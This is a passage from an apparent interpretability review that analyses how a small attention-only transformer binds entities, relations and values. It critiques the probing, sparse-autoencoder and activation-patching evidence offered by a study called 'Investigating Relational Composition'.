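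The two-part arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much weight a half match gets relative to the full match. If the team drew facts uniformly, about 47 per cent of prompts contain at least one half match. If the entity and relation terms are also equally large, the margin is one term in these prompts and two in the rest. A mean margin of 103.2 then implies a term of about 67, or 5.9 after scaling. The full match would get about 380 times the weight of a half match, and over 99 per cent of the attention even in a prompt with two half matches. The model's sharpness, as used in the table above, would be about 6.

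The team compared only commas, although the softmax runs over all positions up to the question mark. The results establish that the heads rank the facts correctly, but not how much of each head's attention goes to commas, which the attention weights would show.

### Why queries and keys from different heads do not match

The team also paired the queries of each second-layer head with the keys of the other. These pairings picked the correct comma about as often as chance and had negative margins. The team takes this as a sign that retrieval works through matching within each head, but the architecture already guarantees that, because the model never compares one head's queries with another head's keys. It would be unsurprising for the mixed pairings to fail however the model worked.

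The reason is that each head has its own arbitrary coordinates for queries and keys. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the general rule: one can multiply a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix $M$ and undo the change by multiplying its key matrix by the inverse transpose of $M$. The head's own scores stay the same:

$$(Mq)^T (M^{-T} k) = q^T M^T M^{-T} k = q^T k.$$

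If we make this change in only one head, its scores against the other head's keys become $q^T M^T k'$, which can take almost any value. Both heads' queries evidently preserve the queried entity and relation, so some choice of $M$ would probably make the mixed pairing succeed too, without changing the model's outputs. Nothing in training favors such a choice. The negative margins provide no further evidence, because a random score is usually lower than the highest of several other random scores.

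A head's matrices matter only through the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, so *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) concludes that a measurement from a single projection matrix describes the representation rather than the head. It would be better to compare the two second-layer heads by their $W_{QK}$ matrices. The heads' nearly equal margins suggest that they may do the same thing, in which case removing one might hardly affect accuracy. Mixed pairings are meaningful in models with grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one set of keys.

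### Splitting a score by its sources

The margins show that the second layer finds the right comma but not which information it uses. For that, one can split each score into the nine terms introduced earlier, one for each pairing of a query part with a key part:

| Part of the query | Comma's embedding | Address head's output at the comma | Content head's output at the comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question mark's embedding | same for all facts | favours certain addresses, whatever the question | favours certain values, whatever the question |
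| Address head's output | same for all facts | can match entity and relation | can match the question with a value |
| Content head's output | same for all facts | may match the entity | may match the queried entity with a value |

(Position embeddings add small exceptions to "same for all facts".) Only the four terms outside the first row and first column can select a fact based on the question. If we subtract each term's value for the strongest distractor from its value for the correct comma, the nine differences add up exactly to the margin of 103, so we can measure each term's share.

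The address head probably supplies nearly all of the margin on both the query and key sides. At a comma, the content head copies the value from the previous position. If it does the same at the question mark, it copies the queried entity, and the second layer could then match entities through the content head's output as well. The address head would then be responsible for only the relation on the query side, but for both the entity and the relation on the key side. Probing the address head at the question mark cannot rule this out, because a variable can be present in one head's output while the next layer uses the copy in another's. *Investigating Relational Composition* does not break down the margin by head.

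*Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) examines a similar difficulty in attention-only masked diffusion language models with 16 heads per layer. These models predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Each hidden position has the same mask token, which is as uninformative as the question mark. In the first layer, one head copies the token to the left of each position and another copies the token to the right. Second-layer heads then match these neighbours to those in an earlier or later passage and copy the token found there.

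For each of these second-layer heads, the researchers split the score between the mask and the correct source position by its query and key parts. In all six models, the largest term was the one in which the same first-layer head supplies both sides. It contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, and every other term contributed less than 2.4. This is direct evidence of Q- and K-composition together, whereas ordinary induction heads need only K-composition. A term's size at the correct position alone does not prove that it does the selecting, since the softmax ignores whatever all positions share. Ablations support the interpretation, however. In the two-layer models, replacing the output of the main left-neighbour head with its average lowered the induction score by more than 2 nats, from a total of between 3.5 and 3.9. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and the score measures how much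 a repeated passage helps the prediction.)

To remove layer normalisation, Catruna and Radoi replaced each vector's spread with a constant, absorbed the resulting linear map into the neighbouring weights and briefly retrained the models. The two-layer models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, barely changed (from 117.5 to 117.2), but their forward induction score fell from 4.13 to 3.67. The modified models therefore have the same kind of circuit as the originals but are not identical to them.

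In a large language model, even the output of a whole head may be too coarse a unit of analysis. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key matrices into sums of rank-one pieces, each with a specialised function, and measures how strongly each pair of pieces interacts, both in the weights and on a particular input.

### Composition from weights and by removal

The two-stage account can also be tested without running any prompts, using the composition scores that Elhage and colleagues compute from the weights. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, derived the exact chance level for these scores. If the directions that one head writes to are random relative to those that the other reads from, the squared score averages $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. In the entity-binding model that is 1/256, so a typical chance score is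 about 0.06. With two heads in each layer and three kinds of composition, there are 12 scores to compute. The two-stage account predicts high Q- and K-composition from the address head and high V-composition from the content head.

High scores would still be only suggestive. In the seven language models that Wang mapped, between 70 and 89 per cent of head pairs scored clearly above or below chance, so a significant score does not single out a circuit, although the strongest scores did recover the known induction circuits. Wang also emphasises that we can learn from the weights which channels a model could use, but not which ones it does use. The standard scores are especially hard to interpret for the lookup task, because they treat the query and key sides separately, while the important term has the address head on both sides at once. Wang proves that the two one-sided scores bound this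 term, so low scores would rule it out, but high scores do not show that it is large.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) gives causal evidence from a model with two layers and one head per layer. Each prompt contains two names, one of them twice, followed by a marker, and the model must return the name that occurs once. Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second layer's queries, keys or values, leaving the other two inputs intact. Accuracy dropped by about 100 per cent for the queries, 27 per cent for the keys and 93 per cent for the values. The queries depend on the first layer because the marker at the end, like the question mark in the lookup task, is the same in every prompt.

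These figures come from a tiny model and only 60 possible prompts, all of which were in its training data. Near-zero accuracy is worse than guessing, so the subtraction must push the second layer toward wrong answers, not just remove information it needs. The experiment shows that the model uses these connections, but the task doesn't require them, since a one-layer model with two heads also solved it perfectly.

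The team did not run the same experiment on the entity-binding model, where it should have a different outcome. Without first-layer output in either the queries or the keys, the model could do little better than guess among the five to eight values in the prompt, so accuracy should fall to about one in six. Removing that output from the values should leave the second layer with only a comma to copy, and accuracy should fall to about one in 100.

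### From the comma to the answer

Once a head has put nearly all its weight on the correct comma, its output is close to $W_{OV}$ times the residual stream there. The part that should determine the answer is the content head's output. We can follow it through the weights, from the embedding of a value token to the logits:

$$T = \sum_{b} W_U\, W^{b}_{OV}\, W^{\text{content}}_{OV}\, W_E.$$

Here $W_E$ contains the embeddings and the sum runs over both second-layer heads. With 100 possible values, the relevant part of $T$ is a 100-by-100 table. The entry in row $t'$ and column $t$ is how much a fact with value $t$ raises the logit of $t'$. Perfect copying requires the largest entry in every column to lie on the diagonal. An equivalent test on activations is to average the content head's output at the commas for each value and pass the 100 averages through the second layer's OV circuits and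 $W_U$.

Elhage and colleagues consider several ways to summarise such tables, which are too large to inspect in a real language model. They mostly use eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model copy. They warn, though, that positive eigenvalues do not guarantee copying for each token. For example, the matrix

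$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -6 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has the eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the first token lowers its own logit and raises that of the second. Counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other is stricter, and it is easy with only 100 values.

How well a head appears to copy depends on the test. Catruna and Radoi plotted the table for one second-layer head with a random sample of 26 tokens and found a clear diagonal. But over the full vocabulary, the copied token had the highest logit for only about one in five source tokens. That is far above chance in a vocabulary of some 50,000, but it means this head alone usually does not determine the answer, and other heads add to the same logits.

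*Investigating Relational Composition* reports no OV test. It states that the content reaches the output after the match, which is a reasonable inference because classifiers can read the value from the content head's result at the comma and the model always answers correctly. But the value could also reach the output without the content head. If the address head always attends to the first two positions of the current block of four, as the prompt format would allow, it writes the address at the position of e52 as well as at the comma. A second-layer head could then match the address at e52 and copy e52 directly from its embedding. The team's comparison of scores left out these positions. The full attention pattern at the question mark would show whether the heads use them. Removing the first layer's output from the values would also test this, because the model would stay accurate if the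 heads copy e52 directly.

The table $T$ also omits other contributions to the logits. The second layer copies the address along with the content, and the residual stream at the question mark already contains the queried entity. If entities and values share a vocabulary, either could raise the logit of e17, a wrong answer. The perfect accuracy shows that the correct value still gets the highest logit, but we would have to calculate each path's contribution to know whether these two are negligible or other paths cancel them.

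### A model described completely by its weights

For the simpler item-label task, Muşat and colleagues carried out a full analysis of this kind. Their model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions but can contain only four kinds of vector: the original embeddings, what the first head copies from them, what the second head copies from them, and what the second head copies from the first head's output. Each kind has 64 members, one for every token and position, so tokens and positions can replace the original dimensions as coordinates.

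In these coordinates, each step of the induction mechanism appears as a single line in a table of weights. In the first layer's 64 by 64 table of scores, the line lies just off the diagonal of the block that compares positions with positions. In the second layer's larger table, the line is the diagonal of the block that compares the query's token with the copied tokens. In a third table, for the output, the diagonal shows that the second head's copy of a token raises that token's logit. The remaining entries are mostly noise from random initialisation and training. The tables give the scores and outputs for any input, so they describe the whole model and not only its behaviour on a test set.

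The entity-binding model is small enough to analyze in the same way. If it has 100 entities, ten relations, two punctuation marks and 35 positions, each of the three sources in the stream after the first layer has 147 coordinates, so each second-layer head has a 441 by 441 table. The large entries should lie in a different block from those of Muşat and colleagues. The question mark has no useful embedding, so the address head's copies should appear on both the query and key sides, with one diagonal for the entities and a shorter one for the relations.

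Muşat and colleagues also proved the order in which the parts develop, under simplifying assumptions that include perpendicular inputs, weights that start at zero and only three trainable parameters. The output layer learns first, in time proportional to the number of pairs $N$. The second layer's matching follows in time proportional to $N^2$, and the first layer's attention to the previous item develops last. The output layer can learn early because untrained attention returns an average of the whole prompt, which already contains a little of the right answer. Matching can develop before the first layer is precise because untrained attention at each label also includes a little of the item beside it. In the lookup task, both the query and the key depend on such averages, so the initial signal for matching should be even weaker.

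## What linear probes and sparse autoencoders can read from the activations

Linear probes revealed the division of labour between the address head and the content head. A linear probe is a simple classifier (or a regression, for numerical variables) trained on a frozen network's activations to test whether a variable can be read from them. The entity-binding work also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features without using labels. The probes read every part of the address perfectly, but the autoencoders recovered it only in part.

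### A probing study step by step

Suppose we want to know whether the content head has copied the value to the comma. We first choose a site (the head's result $z$), a position (the commas) and a variable (E2). We then run the model on many prompts, save $z$ at every comma and label it with the value of that fact. After setting some of the prompts aside, we use the rest to fit a classifier with one weight vector $w_c$ and one bias $b_c$ for each possible value $c$:

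$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot z + b_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'} \cdot z + b_{c'})}.$$

We measure the classifier's accuracy on the prompts we set aside. With 100 equally common values, guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time. If some values are more common than others, we should compare the accuracy with the frequency of the most common value.

There are two reasons to keep the probe linear. Attention heads read the residual stream through matrices, so a linear probe tests for information in a form that a later head could use. A nonlinear probe might compute the variable from other information in the activations, so its success would be weak evidence that the network had computed the variable.

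*Investigating Relational Composition* gives these accuracies:

| Variable | Position | Site | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value (E2) | comma | residual stream before the first layer | 1.13% |
| Value (E2) | comma | address head | 0.0% |
| Value (E2) | comma | content head | 100% |
| Entity and relation as a pair | comma | address head | 100% |
| Queried entity | question mark | address head | 100% |
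| Queried relation | question mark | address head | 100% |

Probes for the entity alone and the relation alone also reached 100 per cent accuracy at the comma. Probes on the residual stream after the first layer, where the outputs of both heads are added, again read the value and the pair perfectly.

A working probe should perform at about chance on the comma, and this one's accuracy is 1.13 per cent. No head has written to the comma yet, and commas can occur at only eight positions in these prompts, so the probe receives at most eight different vectors, none of which depends on the facts. On 8,000 test items, the accuracy of guessing would typically vary by about 0.1 percentage points around 1 per cent.

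The 0.0 per cent score is odd because a probe that guessed at random among 100 values would have a chance of only about $0.99^{8000} \approx 10^{-35}$ of getting all 8,000 items wrong. A probe that always gave the same one of those values would be right about 1 per cent of the time. To be always wrong, a probe must either give an answer that never occurs or use information about the right answer to avoid it. A probe that always answered with E1 would score zero if no fact had the same entity in both places, but training on E2 should push it away from that answer. A simpler possibility is that training failed and the probe settled on a label that no fact in the test set has.

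The team does not explain why the probe scored far below chance. The score gives no sign that the address head contains E2, but it is no better evidence of absence than a score at chance, because it suggests a problem with the measurement. The conclusion that the address head gives E2's position almost no weight depends on this probe, so it would be worth confirming from the attention pattern.

### What a contrast between sites adds

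A single score of 100 per cent could mean only that the variable is readable everywhere in the network, or that the probe is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Comparing sites helps with both problems. The probes for E2 have the same labels and the same form at each site, but they succeed at the content head and fail on the stream before the first layer. The difference must therefore come from the first layer, which moved the value to the comma. Comparing the two heads then indicates which of them moved it.

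Comparing probes across layers can help show where a model makes information available in linear form. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) trained small transformers on number sequences generated by two rules and probed them for which rule was in use. It scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example of one rule above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. First-layer probes stayed near 0.5 in all six models, but probes on the second-layer MLP scored high in every two-layer model. A sequence of 16 numbers normally contains enough information to identify the rule, so the low first-layer scores probably mean that the rule was not yet available in linear form.

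### Why decoding the pair does not show a joint code

The pair probe has to choose among 1,000 combinations of entity and relation, and it never makes a mistake. This might suggest that the address head has a separate code for each combination. But a linear classifier can get the same score by adding an entity score to a relation score. If $a_E$ and $b_R$ are the weight vectors of two perfect probes for the entity and the relation, we can define

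$$w_{ER} = a_E + b_R.$$

If separate linear probes decode the entity and the relation perfectly, a combined probe can score each pair by adding its entity and relation scores, including biases. The highest-scoring pair combines the highest-scoring entity and relation, so the combined probe is also perfect. Its accuracy therefore adds no information about how the activations encode the pair beyond the fact that each part is readable.

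A table of 1,000 unrelated vectors could pass the test as well. Let $m_c$ be the average vector for combination $c$, and suppose that individual vectors lie close to their averages. A classifier that chooses the nearest average will make no mistakes, and this classifier is linear, because

$$\lVert z - m_c \rVert^2 = \lVert z \rVert^2 - 2\, m_c \cdot z + \lVert m_c \rVert^2,$$

and the first term is the same for every $c$. It is equivalent to a probe with $w_c = m_c$ and $b_c = -\tfrac12 \lVert m_c \rVert^2$. Any code that gives each combination its own tight cluster would therefore score 100 per cent. The additivity test can tell a sum from a table, but the pair probe cannot.

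A probe could tell them apart if its label depended on the combination in a way that no sum can express. Take ten entities and ten relations, divide each set into two halves, and label a fact "same" if its entity and relation both come from the first half or both from the second. On an additive code, the probe's preference for "same" over "different" has the form $d(E,R) = a_E + b_R + c$, where $a_E$, $b_R$ and $c$ are now plain numbers. If $E$ and $R$ come from the first halves and $E'$ and $R'$ from the second, then

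$$d(E,R) + d(E',R') = d(E,R') + d(E',R).$$

Labelling all four combinations correctly would require the left side to be positive and the right side negative, so the probe must get at least one wrong and its accuracy can't exceed 75 per cent. On a table of 100 unrelated vectors in 128 dimensions, a linear probe could reach 100 per cent. The experiment would need care because the address is not perfectly additive and a probe can amplify a very small remainder.

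### Control tasks

A probe may reach high accuracy by memorising. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an earlier language model based on recurrent networks. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo cannot have learned these random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word goes with which label. The probe's selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

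A linear probe got 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, which uses random labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3 per cent on the real task but 92.8 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 percentage points.

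Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but those on the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer are more accurate partly because they can recognise individual words more easily.

A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents control tasks as a check on probe capacity, but the method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a simple lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the control task for every word in the training set. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. If it did, the probe should learn random labels equally well from any representation.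 The paper's own prompting-based probe scored lowest on selectivity, which contradicted its other results.

The objection about lookup tables is especially relevant to the entity-binding model because its variables are token identities. If we gave each entity a random label, a linear probe that can pick out each entity separately could predict the labels perfectly by adding up the weights for all entities with the same label. Selectivity would then be zero, even though the address does contain the entity. The team reports no control task, but they would have learned little from this one.

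### Untrained networks

Another safeguard is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. Random matrices do not usually destroy the information in their input, so a probe may succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Hewitt and Liang found that part-of-speech probes scored 96.3 per cent on an untrained recurrent network that used ELMo's word vectors, compared with 96.6 per cent on ELMo's trained second layer.

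*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a neuroscience study where a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to emotion in a dead fish. The test compares a probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on $B$ randomised copies. If $n$ copies do at least as well, the p-value is $(n+1)/(B+1)$. With 100 randomised copies of the language model BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of the trained network, but they did not do significantly better than on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. The paper notes that the other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings.

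For the entity-binding model, the untrained baseline would be well above 1 per cent. A head with small random weights attends almost equally to all previous tokens, so its output at the $n$th comma is roughly an average over $n$ facts. A probe could read which entities are in that average but not which one belongs to the current fact. If entities and values share a vocabulary, the probe would have to guess among $2n$ candidates, and over prompts of five to eight facts it would find the right entity about 19 per cent of the time. The difference between this and the trained head's 100 per cent measures how much the head has learned to select the right tokens.

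### Held-out combinations

Testing on new prompts is a weak safeguard here because the same 1,000 combinations recur across all prompts. If the address head's attention is steady, it writes almost the same vector every time a combination appears, so the test set is largely near copies of the training set. A stricter test would leave some combinations out of the probe's training data but keep each entity and each relation in others. Separate probes for the entity and the relation should then work on the missing combinations if the code is a sum, but fall to chance if it is a table of unrelated vectors.

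The team does not describe how they split the data, and even a clearly described split may be less strict than it sounds. In the study of number sequences, the probe was not trained on the held-out examples, but the transformer could have been, and examples from the same underlying sequence could appear in both the probe's training set and the held-out set.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, report a closely related held-out test. They model a network's hidden vector as a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a role, such as "second position" or "subject", with the item that fills it. They call this a tensor product representation. When the roles are fixed, each term is a fixed matrix applied to the item's vector, as in additive matrix binding. They fitted such sums to small recurrent networks that copy or reverse six-token sequences. When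 they replaced the true hidden vector with the fitted one, the networks still gave the correct output 99.97 per cent of the time on average. In an exploratory experiment, they withheld some item-role pairings during fitting, and the approximation generalised to them.

Zhang and McCoy also derived linear probes directly from the fitted sums, without training them as classifiers, and these did about as well as trained probes. This helps explain why linear probing works so well on additive codes, because reading one part of a sum is a linear operation. However, a variable can be present and usable even when a linear probe scores low on it. In some of the recurrent networks, linear probes could not fully recover the tokens at certain positions, although the networks reproduced every token from the same vector.

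### What a sparse autoencoder does

A probe can find only the variable that we train it to predict. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead tries to discover the variables from unlabelled activations. It rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

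Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the SAE then sets most of the remaining entries to zero so that only a few features are active at once. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible, in the hope that each feature will correspond to something meaningful.

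The team used a BatchTopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 1,024 features and an average of eight active per vector. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced this method, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch of vectors instead of in each vector. For a batch of 100 vectors, it keeps the 800 largest feature strengths, so some vectors can have more than eight active features and others fewer. After training, a fixed threshold usually replaces this selection, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes. The training objective can be reconstruction error alone, as in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which uses a BatchTopK SAE with the same number of features but 64 active on average. That objective does not reward features for matching variables a researcher has in mind.

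The team trained one SAE on the address head's result at the commas and another on the residual stream at the commas after the first layer. The reconstructions explained about 99.9 per cent of the variance in the address head's result and 99.7 per cent in the residual stream.

### Scoring features with best-F1

To see whether single features matched the task's variables, the team used a measure called best-F1. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 commas belong to facts about e17, and that a feature is active at 12 commas, 8 of which are about e17. Its precision is 8/12, the share of its activations that are correct, and its recall is 8/10, the share of e17 facts that it finds. F1 combines the two:

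$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 8}{12 + 10} \approx 0.73.$$

For each entity, such as e17, the team computed the F1 of every feature and took the highest, then averaged these scores across entities. A mean of 1 would require a perfect feature for each entity.

The last column of the table gives the score of a feature that is active at every comma, assuming that all entities, relations and values are equally common:

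| Target | Site | Linear probe | Mean best-F1 | Always-active feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | address head | 100% | 0.585 | 0.02 |
| Relation | address head | 100% | 0.778 | 0.18 |
| Value | residual stream | 100% | 0.958 | 0.02 |
| Entity and relation as a pair | residual stream | 100% | 0.195 | 0.002 |

A feature that is active for exactly two entities has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1 for each of them, so its F1 is 0.67. With three entities, F1 is 0.5. The mean entity score of 0.585 is therefore about what we would see if each feature covered two or three entities. The published averages cannot rule out a mixture of perfect and useless features, which could give the same mean.

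The probe is trained with labels and can combine all the dimensions of the activation, while the SAE is trained without labels and best-F1 allows only one feature per target. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) summarises work in which even probes trained on SAE features do not consistently outperform simple linear baselines.

### Dark matter or the wrong target

Wattenberg and Viégas, whose paper motivated the project, warned that SAEs could fail on representations that combine several items. They use the term "dark matter" for information that a network represents but that methods such as SAEs systematically miss. The pair, with a score of 0.195, looks like an example, because a linear probe reads it perfectly from the residual stream but no small set of SAE features corresponds to it. *Investigating Relational Composition* says that this is "not a full dark-matter result". The abstract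 of *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* goes further, calling the address a concrete example of a representation that the model uses but that an SAE does not cleanly expose.

But the low pair score has a simpler explanation. If the address is the sum of an entity part and a relation part, no direction in the activations represents the pair e17 and r3. A perfect SAE would have one feature for e17 and another for r3, both active at this fact. For the pair, the e17 feature has a recall of 1 but a precision of only one tenth, because it is also active for the other nine relations. Its F1 is $2 \times 0.1 / 1.1 \approx 0.18$. An SAE that recovered the additive code perfectly would therefore get a pair score of about 0.18, close to the 0.195 that the team treats as a weakness. A better test would measure how well the two features together identify the pair, by counting the commas where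 both are active.

Wattenberg and Viégas's analysis would also predict this. They connect dark matter mainly with other schemes. These include tensor products, whose many combinations may be too rare for an SAE to learn, and arbitrary identifier vectors, which link two tokens without describing either. For additive matrix binding, they predict duplicate features, which they call echo features. If a network represents an ordered pair as $x + Ay$ and there are $m$ possible items, an SAE should find $2m$ features, one for each item in each role. In the entity-binding model, e17 would then have one feature for when it is the subject of a fact and another for when it is the value, provided that both roles use the same vocabulary. The paper suggests looking for a single linear map that pairs up many such features. This would be easy to check here because the weights of the two first-layer heads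 already give the directions to compare.

The additive code does not explain the entity and relation scores. Each entity and each relation has its own part in the sum, and the address head has enough dimensions to keep these parts separate, so an SAE could have recovered them perfectly. The additive fit is itself a dictionary of these parts. It has 110 features, two of which are active at a time, and explains 99.8 per cent of the variance between average addresses. The SAE used about four times as many active features to explain 99.9 per cent of the variance between individual addresses, and its features were less interpretable.

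The SAE's settings may be responsible. With 1,024 features available and eight active on average, the SAE can reconstruct a two-part vector in many ways. It could split an entity into several features, use one feature for several entities, or learn one feature for each of the 1,000 combinations. All of these could give an excellent reconstruction, so they would score about the same on the training objective. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* discusses the related concern that pressure toward sparsity can favour features for common combinations over features for their parts, since one active feature is sparser than two. A comment on that post points out that the SAE's training data contain no information about which set of directions the researchers regard as the true features.

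Zhang and McCoy found a similar gap in larger models, using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". They measured how often a feature was stronger when a word was present in a given role than when it was absent. Across six models, the best features of ordinary top-k SAEs scored between 72.5 and 97.9 per cent. Those of SAEs trained with labels scored between 97.3 and 99.99 per cent, so better dictionaries were available. The SAE with the lowest score explained 98 per cent of the variance, so good reconstruction does not guarantee good features.

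Their measure also avoids a weakness of F1, which counts a feature as either active or inactive. A feature that is strong for e17 and weak for ten other entities would get a low F1, even though its strength identifies e17 perfectly. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* makes this point about the bigram-copying model, in which a feature's strength represents the order of two tokens. The entity-binding scores could be higher if the team chose a separate threshold for each feature.

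More fundamental limits of SAEs seem less relevant here. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every SAE architecture assumes a certain geometry and may miss concepts that do not fit it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* attributes some failures to the encoder, which finds the active features in a single step, whereas older methods search for them separately for each input. That problem arises when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which the address head probably does not do.

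The value may also score highly in the residual stream simply because it accounts for most of the variance there. The content head puts nearly all its attention on one token, while the address head divides its attention between two. If that division is even and the two heads' matrices scale vectors by similar amounts, the value accounts for about two thirds of the variance and the entity and relation for about one sixth each. An SAE trained to minimise reconstruction error would then reduce that error most by representing the value well.

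The SAE's output still contains the address. On the same assumptions, the 0.3 per cent of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained amounts to less than 1 per cent of the address's variance, even if the entire error falls on the address. According to the abstract of *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, the model also keeps its full accuracy when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions. The active features therefore contain the information that the second layer needs, but it is spread over several of them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to understand a network by looking at one feature at a time. Training new SAEs with two active features at the address head and three in the residual stream would show how much of the problem comes from the settings.

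## Causal interventions on the address

A probe with perfect accuracy shows that the address is present at the comma, but not that the second layer uses it to find the right fact. To test this, the team changed the address during a forward pass and observed the effect on the answer. Different kinds of intervention support different conclusions.

### Ways to change a forward pass

Ablation tests whether a component's output is necessary by removing the information in it, running the rest of the model as usual, and checking whether the model fails. For the address head at a comma, we could replace the result $z$ with zeros (zero ablation), with its average over many prompts (mean ablation) or with its value in another prompt (resample ablation). Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that researchers disagree on which to use. The choice would matter here because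 mean ablation removes only what distinguishes one fact from another and keeps the part $\mu$ that all addresses share. Zero ablation also removes $\mu$, which may be what draws the second layer's attention to commas at all.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions. Noising copies an activation from a run on a corrupted prompt into a run on a clean one, and if the right answer disappears, the original activation was necessary. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one, and if the right answer returns, the activation was sufficient to restore it.

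Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose the corrupted prompt replaces the fact e17 r3 e52 with e29 r5 e83 but still ends in r3 e17 ?. If we restore only the address, the second layer finds the right comma but copies e83. If we restore only the content, e52 is available again but nothing directs attention to it. Denoising one component at a time would therefore find neither head, although noising either one in the clean run would break the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an AND gate. In an OR gate, where either of two components is enough, noising only one changes nothing. The two second-layer heads may form an OR gate.

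A patch normally affects every later component that reads the activation. Path patching limits it to one chosen reader, so it tests the route that information takes. The address at comma $j$ reaches the second layer's keys and also its values. If $\Delta$ is the change in the address head's contribution to the residual stream, a path patch on the keys alone gives

$$k'_j = W_K (x_j + \Delta), \qquad v'_j = W_V x_j.$$

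Attention knockout blocks one position from attending to another, by setting their score to minus infinity before the softmax. The blocked weight becomes zero and the other weights grow in proportion:

$$A'_{im} = \frac{A_{im}}{1 - A_{ij}} \quad \text{for } m \neq j.$$

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) gets the same result by setting the attention weight to zero after the softmax and rescaling the rest. The study trained four-layer models on short profiles of people that mostly obeyed rules such as "Alice is a builder". Blocking attention from the last token to the name that triggers a rule made the models break the rules more often, especially when the blocking was in early layers. Knockout tests whether the model needs a direct connection between two positions in a given layer, but it does not show what information the connection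 carries.

### The relocation experiment

The team patched the address head's result $z$, which they had also probed. In the example prompt, the question is r3 e17 ?, the answer is e52, and e40 r1 e75 is one of the distractors. The intervention overwrites this distractor's address with one that matches the question. The comma after e75 then has the address of e17 r3, but its content is still e75.

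When the team changed only this address, the model's prediction became uncertain between e52 and e75. When they also corrupted the original address at the comma after e52, the prediction switched to e75. The logit of the distractor's value minus the logit of the correct value averaged −24.46 before the changes and +24.49 after both. A difference of 24.5 means odds of about 40 billion to one, so the prediction was nearly certain both before and after the switch.

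*Investigating Relational Composition* gives no figure for relocation alone. It also does not describe how the team chose the distractor or corrupted the original address, or report how much the results varied between prompts.

### Deriving the outcomes from the softmax

Let $t$ and $d$ be the commas of the target and the distractor, and suppose that the second layer attends only to these two. Let $G$ be the logit advantage that a value gets when its comma receives all the attention. The model has no MLPs, so its logits are linear in the attention weights (provided that any final layer normalisation has a nearly constant scale). The logit difference is then

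$$D = G\,(A_d - A_t) = G \tanh\!\left(\frac{s_d - s_t}{2}\right).$$

The second step uses $A_t + A_d = 1$ and the softmax identity $A_d / A_t = e^{s_d - s_t}$. With two second-layer heads, $D$ is the sum of two such terms.

Before the intervention, $s_t$ is much higher than $s_d$, so $D = -G$, and the reported baseline implies that $G$ is about 24.5. Copying the address gives the two commas nearly the same key. Their scores are then equal, each gets half the attention, and $D$ is zero. Corrupting the original address lowers $s_t$, so all the attention goes to the distractor and $D = +G$. The final figure should therefore equal the baseline with its sign reversed, and it does to within 0.03. If the original comma had kept 1 per cent of the attention, the final figure would have been about 0.5 lower.

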